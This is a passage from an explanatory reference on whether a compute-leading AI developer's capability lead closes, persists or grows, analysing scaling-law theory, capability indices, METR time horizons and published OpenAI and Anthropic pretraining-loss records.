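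The evidence from language is weaker. The team examined Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at a particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain only if those tokens need several skills. To find the skills, the team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways. One group contained tokens that continued a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell roughly as a power law with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08, and the team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

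Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption. Henighan and colleagues had earlier found that the loss on nearly every individual image they examined followed a smooth power law plus a constant. However, an image contains thousands of tokens, and averaging the loss over them could hide many small jumps.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ordered list but relaxes the assumption that a model either has a skill or doesn't. A model can partly learn a pattern, as long as the partly learned patterns are few compared with the learned ones. The number of learned patterns then grows as a power of parameters, data or training steps, whichever is scarcest. A fixed ratio in that resource gives a fixed ratio of patterns learned, as in the earlier theory. This ratio may be smaller than in that theory, though, because the number of patterns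 needn't grow in proportion to the number of parameters, N. In one experiment it grew as N^0.53, and at that rate 3.3 times the parameters would give only 1.9 times the patterns. The experiments used only synthetic data with a built-in power law, so they confirm that the mechanism works when the data have this structure but leave open whether language does.

### What are the extra skills worth?

By construction, the skills that only the leader has are the ones least often needed to predict text. Some may be useless, such as remembering the minor characters of a forgotten novel. Others, such as spotting a subtle flaw in encryption software, may be highly valuable despite being rarely needed.

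In this theory, whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how quickly value falls from common skills to rarer ones. Suppose skills are ranked from most to least common, and the value of skill k is proportional to k^(−w). The leader's advantage is the total value of the skills between n and 3.3n, which is proportional to n^(1−w). As both developers scale up, this advantage grows if w is less than 1, stays constant if w is 1, and shrinks if w is greater than 1. In text, frequency falls with an exponent of 1 + z, or about 1.35, so a skill ten times further down the list comes up 22 times less often. If its value also falls 22-fold, the advantage shrinks at the same rate as the loss gap. If its value falls less than tenfold, the advantage grows. No one has measured w, and it probably varies between occupations.

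A follower can also change the order of the list. The frequency of a skill depends on the training text, so a developer that adds security research or mathematics moves those skills nearer to the top. It still can't learn as many skills as the leader, but it can choose which ones to learn. A fixed ratio in the total number of skills therefore doesn't guarantee the leader an advantage in any particular one, which matters especially if governments or companies care most about a few.

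### Learning near the floor

Henighan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that reducing the last part of the loss can be useful. They trained models of different sizes to generate 32-by-32-pixel pictures, then replaced each model's output layer with a simple classifier and trained the whole network further to recognise the objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Beyond about 10 million parameters, the loss on generating pictures was levelling off near its floor. Classification kept improving with model size, and both its loss and its error rate followed a power law with no sign of a floor. The team concluded that a great deal of information about what pictures show may lie in the "last few bits".

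In the formula for picture generation, going from 10 million to 100 million parameters lowers the loss from 2.41 to 2.36 nats per token, or about 2%. Most of that loss is irreducible, so the same change cuts the reducible part by 26%. A picture has 3,072 tokens, so the small change per token adds up to about 170 nats per picture. This counts against judging models by their full loss and fits the view that the reducible loss matters more.

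The experiment gives less support to the claim that capability gaps persist. If the classification error rate follows a power law, a model ten times as large as another makes a fixed fraction of the smaller one's errors, but the difference between their accuracies in percentage points still shrinks towards zero as both models grow. The experiment therefore can't settle whether the ratio or the difference matters more.

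Henighan and colleagues also suggest that pretraining may have helped by acting as a regulariser, keeping the networks from memorising the labelled photographs instead of learning general rules. Networks trained only on the labelled photographs did overfit, and pretraining made almost no difference to the smallest models. If regularisation is the main reason for the improvement, a follower with more labelled photographs might get much of the same benefit without a better generative model.

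## Which measures of capability make the gap close, persist or grow?

A developer with ten times its rival's compute can have a shrinking lead on one measure of capability and a growing lead on another, even when both measures are calculated from the same results. In chess, for example, a common rating method gives each program a strength, defined so that a program of strength 3 wins three games for every one it loses to a program of strength 1. Strength has no upper limit, but the win rate against any fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, a budget smartphone can now beat a world champion. Someone who only wants to beat humans therefore gains nothing from a stronger program, although the best programs may keep increasing their lead over the phone in strength.

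### Meek and mighty measures

Fogelson and colleagues classify measures by what happens when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than another's. Write P(C) for the performance of a model trained with effective compute C. They require P to be smooth and never to fall as compute rises, since a developer whose new model is worse can keep using the old one. The follower's compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, with both factors above 1. The measure is meek if

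P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as the years t go by, for every such a and b and every starting compute C₀. Otherwise it is mighty. The gap on a mighty measure doesn't have to grow, and may settle at a constant.

The simplest theorem is that every bounded measure is meek, meaning that the gap between the two developers' scores approaches zero. A score that never falls as compute grows and has an upper limit must approach some value M. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores approach the same M. The proof doesn't show how long this takes, and the gap can widen for years before it narrows.

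For unbounded measures, whether the gap closes depends on how fast performance P grows compared with ln ln C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two budgets are t ln a + ln C₀ and t ln b + ln C₀, and their ratio approaches ln b / ln a. Taking logarithms again turns this ratio into a difference, so the developers end up a constant ln(ln b / ln a) apart on a ln ln C axis. The performance gap is that distance times the average slope of P between them, so it vanishes only if the slope does. If the slope eventually only rises or only falls, the gap vanishes exactly when P grows more slowly than ln ln C.

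Very few unbounded measures grow that slowly. Squaring compute from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP raises ln ln C by only 0.69. In *Meek Models*, effective compute rises 14-fold a year for the leader and 3.92-fold for the follower. At those rates, the leader would stay 0.66 ahead forever on a measure equal to ln ln C.

The same measures are meek if the two budgets grow as different powers of time instead of exponentially, and the logarithms of the budgets again keep a constant ratio. But the compute ratio still grows without limit, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that much slower divergence could change the results for unbounded measures. Two developers with a fixed compute ratio don't diverge in this sense, because the ratio between their budgets never grows.

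### The test for a fixed ratio

The following result for a fixed ratio is this reference's own derivation, which adapts their method. If the leader always has r times the follower's compute, the logarithms of the two budgets differ by a constant, ln r. One logarithm is therefore enough to put the developers a constant distance apart. Let D(C) be the slope of P on a chart with ln C along the bottom. The gap is the area under D between the two developers:

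P(rC) − P(C) = ∫ D d(ln C), from C to rC

Suppose again that the slope eventually only rises or only falls. The gap then lies between D(C) × ln r and D(rC) × ln r, so it tends to zero exactly when D does. By L'Hôpital's rule, D and P/ln C have the same limit. Therefore

P(rC) − P(C) → 0 exactly when P(C)/ln C → 0

If P/ln C tends to a positive constant s, the gap tends to s × ln r. If P/ln C grows without limit, so does the gap.

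The condition on the slope excludes some cases that could matter. For example, capability might jump by one unit each time compute reaches 10, 10^4, 10^9, 10^16 and so on times its starting value. The jumps become rarer, and capability grows only as the square root of log C. But whenever a jump lies between the two developers' compute levels, the leader is a full unit ahead. So the gap keeps closing and reopening if progress comes from ever rarer breakthroughs of equal value.

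For smoother measures, the two tests give these results:

| Measure | Gap if the leader's compute grows exponentially faster | Gap if the leader always has r times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure with an upper limit | closes | closes |
| √(log log C) | closes | closes |
| log log C | tends to a constant | closes |
| √(log C) | grows | closes |
| log C | grows | constant |
| C^0.1 | grows | grows |

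If a measure is meek, meaning its gap closes even when the leader's compute grows exponentially faster, its gap also closes at a fixed ratio r, because such a leader eventually has more than r times the follower's compute. Log log C and all measures between it and log C are not meek, but their gaps still close at a fixed ratio. The gap in ln ln C is then ln(1 + ln r / ln C), where C is the follower's compute. For r = 10, the gap is 0.041 when the follower has 10^24 FLOP and 0.036 when it has 10^27, so it closes extremely slowly.

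### One pair of developers on five scales

The next table applies the fixed-ratio test to a leader with ten times the follower's compute. Each column gives the leader's advantage on a different scale:

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Percentage score (points) | Score linear in log C (points) | Task length (hours) | Reducible loss (nats) | −log₁₀ of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 26 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.048 | 0.18 |
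| 10^25 | 15 | 10 | 5.2 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
| 10^26 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 0.021 | 0.18 |
| 10^27 | 2 | 10 | 42 | 0.014 | 0.18 |

The percentage score comes from an invented test on which the follower starts at 50% and the odds of a right answer grow as the square root of compute. The gap in percentage scores closes because both scores approach 100%. The odds have no ceiling, and the leader's odds are always 3.2 times the follower's.

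The score that is linear in log C rises ten points for every tenfold increase in compute, so a leader with ten times the follower's compute is always ten points ahead. Task length starts at one hour for the follower and grows as C^0.454, an exponent estimated from real models. The leader's task length is always 2.8 times the follower's, but the difference between them grows from under two hours to 42 hours.

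The last two columns show the same quantity, calculated from the refitted Chinchilla curve. The gap in nats closes, as before, but the logarithm has no lower limit, and the gap on that scale stays at γ log₁₀ r, or 0.18. For task errors, Fogelson and colleagues call the corresponding scale the number of nines of reliability. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds one nine and removes nine errors in ten. If errors are proportional to reducible loss, a tenfold compute lead always adds 0.18 of a nine, and a whole extra nine would take about 400,000 times the compute.

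### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, each model has one capability, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The fit uses no information about compute.

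Ho and colleagues then compared capability with training compute in three families of Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. They modelled capability as a linear function of the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability on average, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 across families.

Two models scored on both scales let us convert this into ECI points. According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI set the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those models are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, though it tested GPT-5 at a higher reasoning setting. A tenfold compute lead therefore corresponds to roughly 9 ECI points, or 7 to 11 across the three families. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September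 2024, so 9 points is about eight months of progress. That is shorter than the 17-month lag in raw compute because better methods, if both developers have them, also bring the follower closer to the leader's present level.

The straight line is fitted to only twelve models, and the newest family, Llama 3.1, seems to depart from it. Meta trained the three main Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their compute is roughly proportional to their size. Epoch AI's scores are 115.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 for the one with 70 billion and 129.0 for the one with 405 billion. The score rises by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute between the 8 and 70 billion models, but by only 4.6 between the 70 and 405 billion models. If gains keep falling towards zero, the ECI grows more slowly than log C and the gap closes. But the 90% interval for the smallest model runs from 104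 to 121, and the larger models were trained on less text per parameter, which may explain part of the slowdown.

With a fixed compute ratio, the gap stays constant if capability rises in a straight line with log C, but even a slight bend in that line can make the gap close or grow in the long run. A slight bend matters much less over the next few tenfold increases in compute. If one tenfold increase adds 9 points and the next adds 8.5, the advantage of a leader with ten times the compute shrinks by only half a point.

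A deeper problem is that the benchmark scores don't determine the units. Replace each capability x by A = e^x and each difficulty by B, its exponential. The formula becomes

score = A^slope / (A^slope + B^slope)

Both scales predict the same scores for every model. A tenfold compute lead is a constant 0.39 units on the original scale, while on the new one the leader's capability is always 1.5 times the follower's, and the difference grows without limit. The two scales are related in the same way as a logarithmic chess rating such as Elo and the strength it represents. The constant ECI gap is thus partly a result of how the researchers wrote the curve. The logistic curve that Epoch AI fits to each benchmark can also convert the ECI back into percentages. On any one benchmark, a constant ECI gap eventually becomes a score gap that shrinks toward zero.

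### Time horizons

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by how long tasks take humans. It timed software engineers on most of 228 tasks, used expert estimates for the rest, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%.

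*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* finds that time horizon follows roughly a power law in compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with an exponent of 0.454. The task lengths in the five-scale table are based on this exponent. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with their capability score (R² = 0.85). Combining that relationship with their estimates for compute gives an exponent of 0.62 and a horizon for the leader about four times the follower's, with a range of 2.8 to 5.5 across the Llama families. All these multiples are larger than the 1.5 that follows from reducible loss if errors occur at a constant rate.

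Both routes imply a constant ratio and a growing difference, but the data can't establish that this continues. Many of the time horizons in the Llama and Qwen comparison are estimates from other benchmarks, and the points level off at the top. Adjusting for models that weren't compute-optimal removes some of the bend and raises R² from 0.906 to 0.949. The same paper also fits a curve whose exponent falls as compute grows. This raises R² to 0.972, but an extra parameter can easily do that. The curve has a maximum time horizon, so every gap would eventually close, and the 30 data points are compatible with both this outcome and a constant ratio.

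Even a constant ratio of horizons may not be a constant lead in ability. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take to do it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the line with a flexible rising curve and refitted the results of 26 models. Their curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's did on all twelve measures they tried.

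If ability rises linearly with log compute, a fixed compute ratio would give a constant gap in ability. The ratio of horizons, however, would be large while both developers were in the flat region and smaller once they had left it. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), better than their own corrected horizons did. METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart may therefore be closer to a measure of ability than of task length. The tasks end at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the relation between human time and difficulty stays roughly linear beyond that.

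The size of the gap also depends on the required success rate. One common formula for the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the scale and κ equals 1 if the risk of failure per minute is constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Two developers' models that both complete eight-hour tasks half the time can therefore differ widely at 99% reliability, where a model with κ = 0.9 can handle tasks of about four minutes and one with κ = 0.6 tasks of about 25 seconds. The same paper adds that a low κ needn't mean that the risk falls during a task, since a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve.

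The human baseline and the type of task also affect the result. For that reason, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark.

### What is the lead worth?

How a measure of capability grows with compute determines whether the gap on that measure eventually closes. The choice of measure depends on what better performance is worth to the person using the AI. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be right as often as possible. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can complete at a tolerable error rate.

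The two engineers would see the gap between the follower's and the leader's models change in opposite directions. In the five-scale table, the follower's model starts with a 50% horizon of 1 hour and the leader's with one of 2.8 hours. METR's finding that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon sets the shape of the success curve, which gives the models success rates of 23% and 43% on four-hour tasks. After both developers have increased their compute a thousandfold, the horizons are 23 and 65 hours, and the success rates are 82% and 92%. The leader's advantage has fallen from 19 points to 10 for the engineer who checks every four hours, but it has grown from less than two hours to 42 for the engineer who wants long tasks.

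The harm done by each error can also change. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of misaligned behaviour, which may do more harm as models become more powerful, even if it becomes rarer. Under the refitted curve, the difference between two developers' error rates falls by about a third for every tenfold increase in compute. If the harm from each error rises by more than half over the same increase, the difference in harm grows.

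In direct competition, the result depends on both developers' models, so Fogelson and colleagues exclude winner-takes-all contests from their classification. They cite studies of Hex, Connect Four, chess and Go in which playing strength grew roughly as a power of compute, C^q. At a fixed compute ratio r, the leader then beats the follower with probability r^q / (1 + r^q). As C grows, both programs' win rates against a fixed third opponent approach 100%, but the leader's win rate against the follower stays the same unless both approach perfect play.

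For other purposes, all that matters is whether a model can do a particular task, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The leader's advantage then lasts only until the follower's model can do it too. A higher score also gives no practical advantage until the model meets the standard the user needs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, according to its *Our latest work*.

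## What do measured losses and capability scores show?

Until late 2026, most evidence on loss and capability came from small experimental models and open-weight models, because the leading developers rarely published their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic then released records in which loss and capability often changed at different times. OpenAI's models became much more capable between 2024 and 2025, while their loss stayed almost the same. In 2026 their loss began to fall several times faster, but capability indices kept rising at the same pace as before.

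### The published records

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. The test text was a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase, held out from training. Pachocki wanted developers to compare losses and use them in shared safety standards, and accepted that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal for each company to adopt limits based partly on loss and not cross them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

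Two days later, METR published an analysis of the same 13 models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two joined straight lines to loss against release date, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 nats in the roughly three years before the break and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, METR also gives a range of four to ten times for the acceleration, depending on how one fits the trend.

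Progress has been less even than the straight lines suggest. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. The larger GPT-4.5 did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Sustained improvement began with GPT-5.3.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, then published the company's own loss curve on 4 December, after which METR updated its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

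Each company measured loss on its own code, so the difference between their losses doesn't give the absolute gap. The reducible-loss ratio can't be calculated either, because it also requires the entropy floor of each company's code. The records show only how each company's loss changed over time.

The measured losses put a lower limit on OpenAI's reducible loss. If METR's slope is right, at least 0.12 nats of OpenAI's loss on code in February 2026 was reducible, because OpenAI has since reduced it by that much. The refitted Chinchilla curve gives only 0.063 nats of reducible loss on web text at 10^26 FLOP. Code and web text have different irreducible losses and different scaling curves, so the small reducible losses in the Chinchilla tables can't be used to estimate how much further today's developers can reduce their loss on code.

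### Why did OpenAI's loss fall faster?

Under a power law, steady growth in compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, differentiating E + K × C^(−γ) with respect to time gives

yearly fall in loss ≈ γ × R × ln g

With constant g, the yearly fall shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss R. For the fall to become 7.1 times larger with the same γ, ln g must rise at least 7.1-fold. A developer whose effective compute had been tripling every year would then need to multiply it by more than 2,000 a year, which isn't believable. If the earlier growth was only 1.5-fold a year, the new rate would be about 18-fold, which is plausible because fivefold growth in training compute and Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold growth in efficiency would together give 50-fold. So if one power law describes the whole record, the period before 2026,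 when OpenAI's base models hardly improved, was probably the unusual one.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, reaches a similar conclusion from public information. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used its accumulated compute for a series of larger runs. There was time for this, since gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis, without claiming it is certainly true, and criticises METR's analysis for leaving it out.

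Anthropic's record gives some support to gw's explanation that the acceleration came mostly from OpenAI clearing a backlog. If so, a company without the earlier flat period should show a weaker break, and Anthropic does. OpenAI can use up a two-year backlog only once, so a steep decline that lasted well into 2027 would need another cause, possibly AI-assisted research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Pachocki's view that a burst of better training algorithms, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027.

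The break could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. According to Ivanov, Ord argues that recent models' training focuses more on code, which would lower their loss on code more than on other text. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data among the unglamorous choices that can still improve pretraining.

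If OpenAI did increase that share in early 2026, a single-curve formula would count the change as a jump in effective compute. A rival with the same chips could get much of the same improvement by changing its own data. Ivanov found that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text correlate strongly across open-weight models, which weakens Ord's objection. But the comparison was between models from different developers, so it can't show whether OpenAI's training data changed. Losses on individual datasets also correlated less reliably than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single codebase.

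A change of tokeniser may also distort the chart. OpenAI switched to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose, for illustration, that the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that needed 5% fewer nats for the whole text would then have the same loss per token as before, so the chart would miss an improvement of about 0.045 nats, or two years' progress at the pre-2026 rate. This could make the earlier trend look too flat, but a change made in 2024 couldn't by itself cause a break in 2026.

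### Large gains at the same loss

In 2024 there was good evidence that models with equal loss were equally capable, at least among base models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on different amounts of the same text. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, including school mathematics, they did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2 nats, and then improved steadily. Gadre and colleagues later successfully predicted average task error from loss, which is consistent with this finding.

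Du and colleagues' result applies to one training corpus, one tokeniser and one architecture, so 2.2 nats is not a general threshold. No one could use it to predict future abilities from OpenAI's chart, either. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Post-training breaks the link between loss and capability much more severely. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's post on a Japanese site whose articles Claude writes, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

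| Model | Base-model loss (nats) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o, with a loss only 0.002 nats lower. It also scores 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 has the lower loss. The same summary gives scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, whose losses were almost identical.

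The often-repeated comparison of 127 and 149 seems to come from Kaplan's post. Lorica repeats the two scores without naming the index. oaoage, which cites Kaplan's post, calls the index AECI rather than ECI, presumably meaning Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The two scales appear to match, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on AECI and Epoch AI also fixes it at 130 on the ECI. The losses in the comparison come from the record Pachocki published.

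Kaplan attributes gains like these to large-scale reinforcement learning, which, as Techkoll reports, raised capability a lot but hardly changed loss. OpenAI's chart gives each base model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, so these gains don't contradict the scaling laws. Kaplan still considers loss a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

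Capability gained at the same loss can outweigh a fixed compute advantage. At roughly 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a 280-fold increase in pretraining compute. The range of 7 to 11 points from the Llama families gives 100-fold to about 1,400-fold. These conversions are rough because they apply a relationship from Llama models to OpenAI's. Even the lowest figure is well above ten, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could have overtaken it by adopting reasoning training first. If both adopted it at the same time and benefited equally, the capability gap between them would not change.

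A developer can also change a model's measured loss without changing what the model can do. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that training choices and the test's format can affect the measurement. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be arbitrarily capable otherwise. Kaplan's remaining objection to a limit on loss is that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

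### Why did the capability indices not speed up?

The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. Loss shows a sharp break, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows one at that point. Loss probably reflects some aspects of intelligence, so a sharp break in it should also appear in measures of capability. Three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, addressed the mismatch in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes.

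Their proposed explanation is that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Improving that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. OpenAI's models have relied on pretraining and on better use of output tokens to different degrees over time, and both indices let models use output tokens flexibly. Slower gains from output tokens could therefore have hidden faster gains from pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that receives less review than its research reports.

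*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 OpenAI study that Pachocki co-advised, found that lower base-model perplexity improves reasoning when a model can't write out its steps. This suggests a way to test METR's explanation. If lower loss mainly improves what a model can do without written reasoning, tests that don't allow it should show a break in early 2026, even though the indices don't.

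The size of the change in loss is a problem for the hypothesis. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 nats lower. Other changes must account for some of that difference. If lower loss accounts for only a quarter of it, each one-nat drop in loss would add about 89 points, and pretraining would have added 2 points a year before the break and 14 a year after it. Fourteen points is about the whole yearly rise of the ECI frontier since September 2024, so gains from output tokens would have had to drop from about 12 points a year to almost nothing just as pretraining sped up. If lower loss accounts for all 10 points, pretraining alone would have added 56 points a year from February 2026, which nobody observed.

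So a one-nat reduction in loss on OpenAI's code probably corresponded to a much smaller capability gain in 2026 than the comparison with GPT-4.5 suggests. That could happen if the newer models had become especially good at code like OpenAI's, as Ord suspects. Alternatively, another developer may be setting the overall frontier, so the frontier may not reflect OpenAI's acceleration.

The blogger nostalgebraist writes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of running comments, that the ECI frontier began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models caused that change. Anthropic's ECI trend did not speed up until late 2025, when its slope also roughly doubled, and Anthropic's models have since become the frontier. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic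 adopted later than OpenAI.

If that is right, each developer's capability jumped when it adopted a particular method, and neither jump needed a matching fall in loss. The capability gap would then have changed between the two jumps for reasons that a compute ratio can't account for. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in 2024, when its capability trend steepened.

### Ivanov's regression

OpenAI's figures compare a few models from one company. Ivanov's regression on open-weight models gives a broader estimate of how much capability improves at the same loss. The regression covers every reasoning model that had an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on Ivanov's machine. The 19 models included were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

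Ivanov measured each base model's loss on three mixtures of three datasets each: web text, code and miscellaneous text. All the text was newer than the models' training data, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences between tokenisers. The regression then predicts the ECI score from two variables:

ECI = a − b × L + c × t

Here L is the base model's loss, t is the release date of the post-trained model, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90). The fitted value of c is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have base models with the same loss, the one released a year later should therefore score about 6.9 points higher.

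For comparison, Ivanov used Epoch AI's method to calculate how fast the open-weight frontier had been rising since reasoning models appeared. The trend was 13.3 points a year, with a 90% interval of 11.6 to 14.9; the same method gives 16.6 points a year for the overall frontier. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives the 52%. The choice between web text, code and miscellaneous text hardly affected the result. Restricting the sample to a single laboratory's models changed it more, but 52% stayed inside the error bars of every variant. Ivanov concludes that if the result also held for the closed frontier, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

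The date in this regression stands for everything that improved over time without lowering loss. That includes better reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and possibly distillation from stronger models. Some of these improvements take a lot of compute and others take little, so 6.9 points a year doesn't measure how much a given amount of post-training compute raises scores.

The estimate also leaves out the largest gain in OpenAI's record. All 19 models already reason before answering, so the sample contains no jump like the one from GPT-4o to o3, which added 22 points in about a year. As a forecast, 6.9 would be too low if developers found a new method of similar importance, and too high if they ran out of easy improvements to post-training.

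Applied to a leader and a follower, the formula separates two parts of the capability gap. Suppose the follower learns of post-training improvements d years after the leader. Then

ECI gap = b × (L_follower − L_leader) + c × d

At a fixed compute ratio, the loss gap in the first term shrinks to zero, but the second term stays constant. With c at 6.9 and a delay of six months, the leader would keep an advantage of about 3.5 points however small the loss gap became. If the follower copied improvements immediately, the whole gap would close. A fixed compute ratio does not imply a constant delay, and the regression includes no data that could test whether the delay is constant.

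### A closing gap and a constant one fit the same data

Ivanov's formula is linear in loss, so the part of the gap that comes from pretraining must eventually close at a fixed compute ratio. Ho and colleagues' line, in which capability rises with the logarithm of compute, implies that the gap stays constant. Both formulas can fit the same limited set of models because loss is nearly linear in log compute over a limited range.

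On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a straight line in log C explains 98.9% of the variation in loss across a hundredfold range of compute, and 97.6% across a thousandfold range. The curvature that distinguishes the two formulas accounts for the remaining one or two per cent. Ivanov's regression leaves 10% of the variation in scores unexplained, so curvature of that size could easily go undetected.

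Some invented scores make the problem concrete. Suppose a model's score rises by 18 points between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. One analyst fits a score linear in log compute, and another fits a score linear in the refitted loss, with both formulas matching at the two ends. The table gives the lead each formula predicts for a developer with ten times the follower's compute:

| Follower's compute (FLOP) | Lead if the score is linear in log compute | Lead if the score is linear in loss |
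|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| 10^24 | 9.0 | 7.2 |
| 10^25 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| 10^26 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 10^27 | 9.0 | 2.1 |

Between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, the scores predicted by the two formulas differ by at most 1.8 points. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model is 17 points wide. With uncertainty that large, the analysts would need many models to distinguish the formulas in this range. By 10^27 FLOP, however, one formula predicts a lead more than four times as large as the other does.

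Even with direct measurements of loss, the analyst has to choose how the capability score depends on loss, and that choice determines whether the gap closes. A score linear in the logarithm of the reducible loss gives a constant gap, as does a score linear in log compute, but a score linear in the loss itself gives a gap that closes. To compare the two loss-based scores, the analyst must subtract a floor from the measured loss before taking the logarithm, and a small error in the floor changes how much the resulting curve bends.

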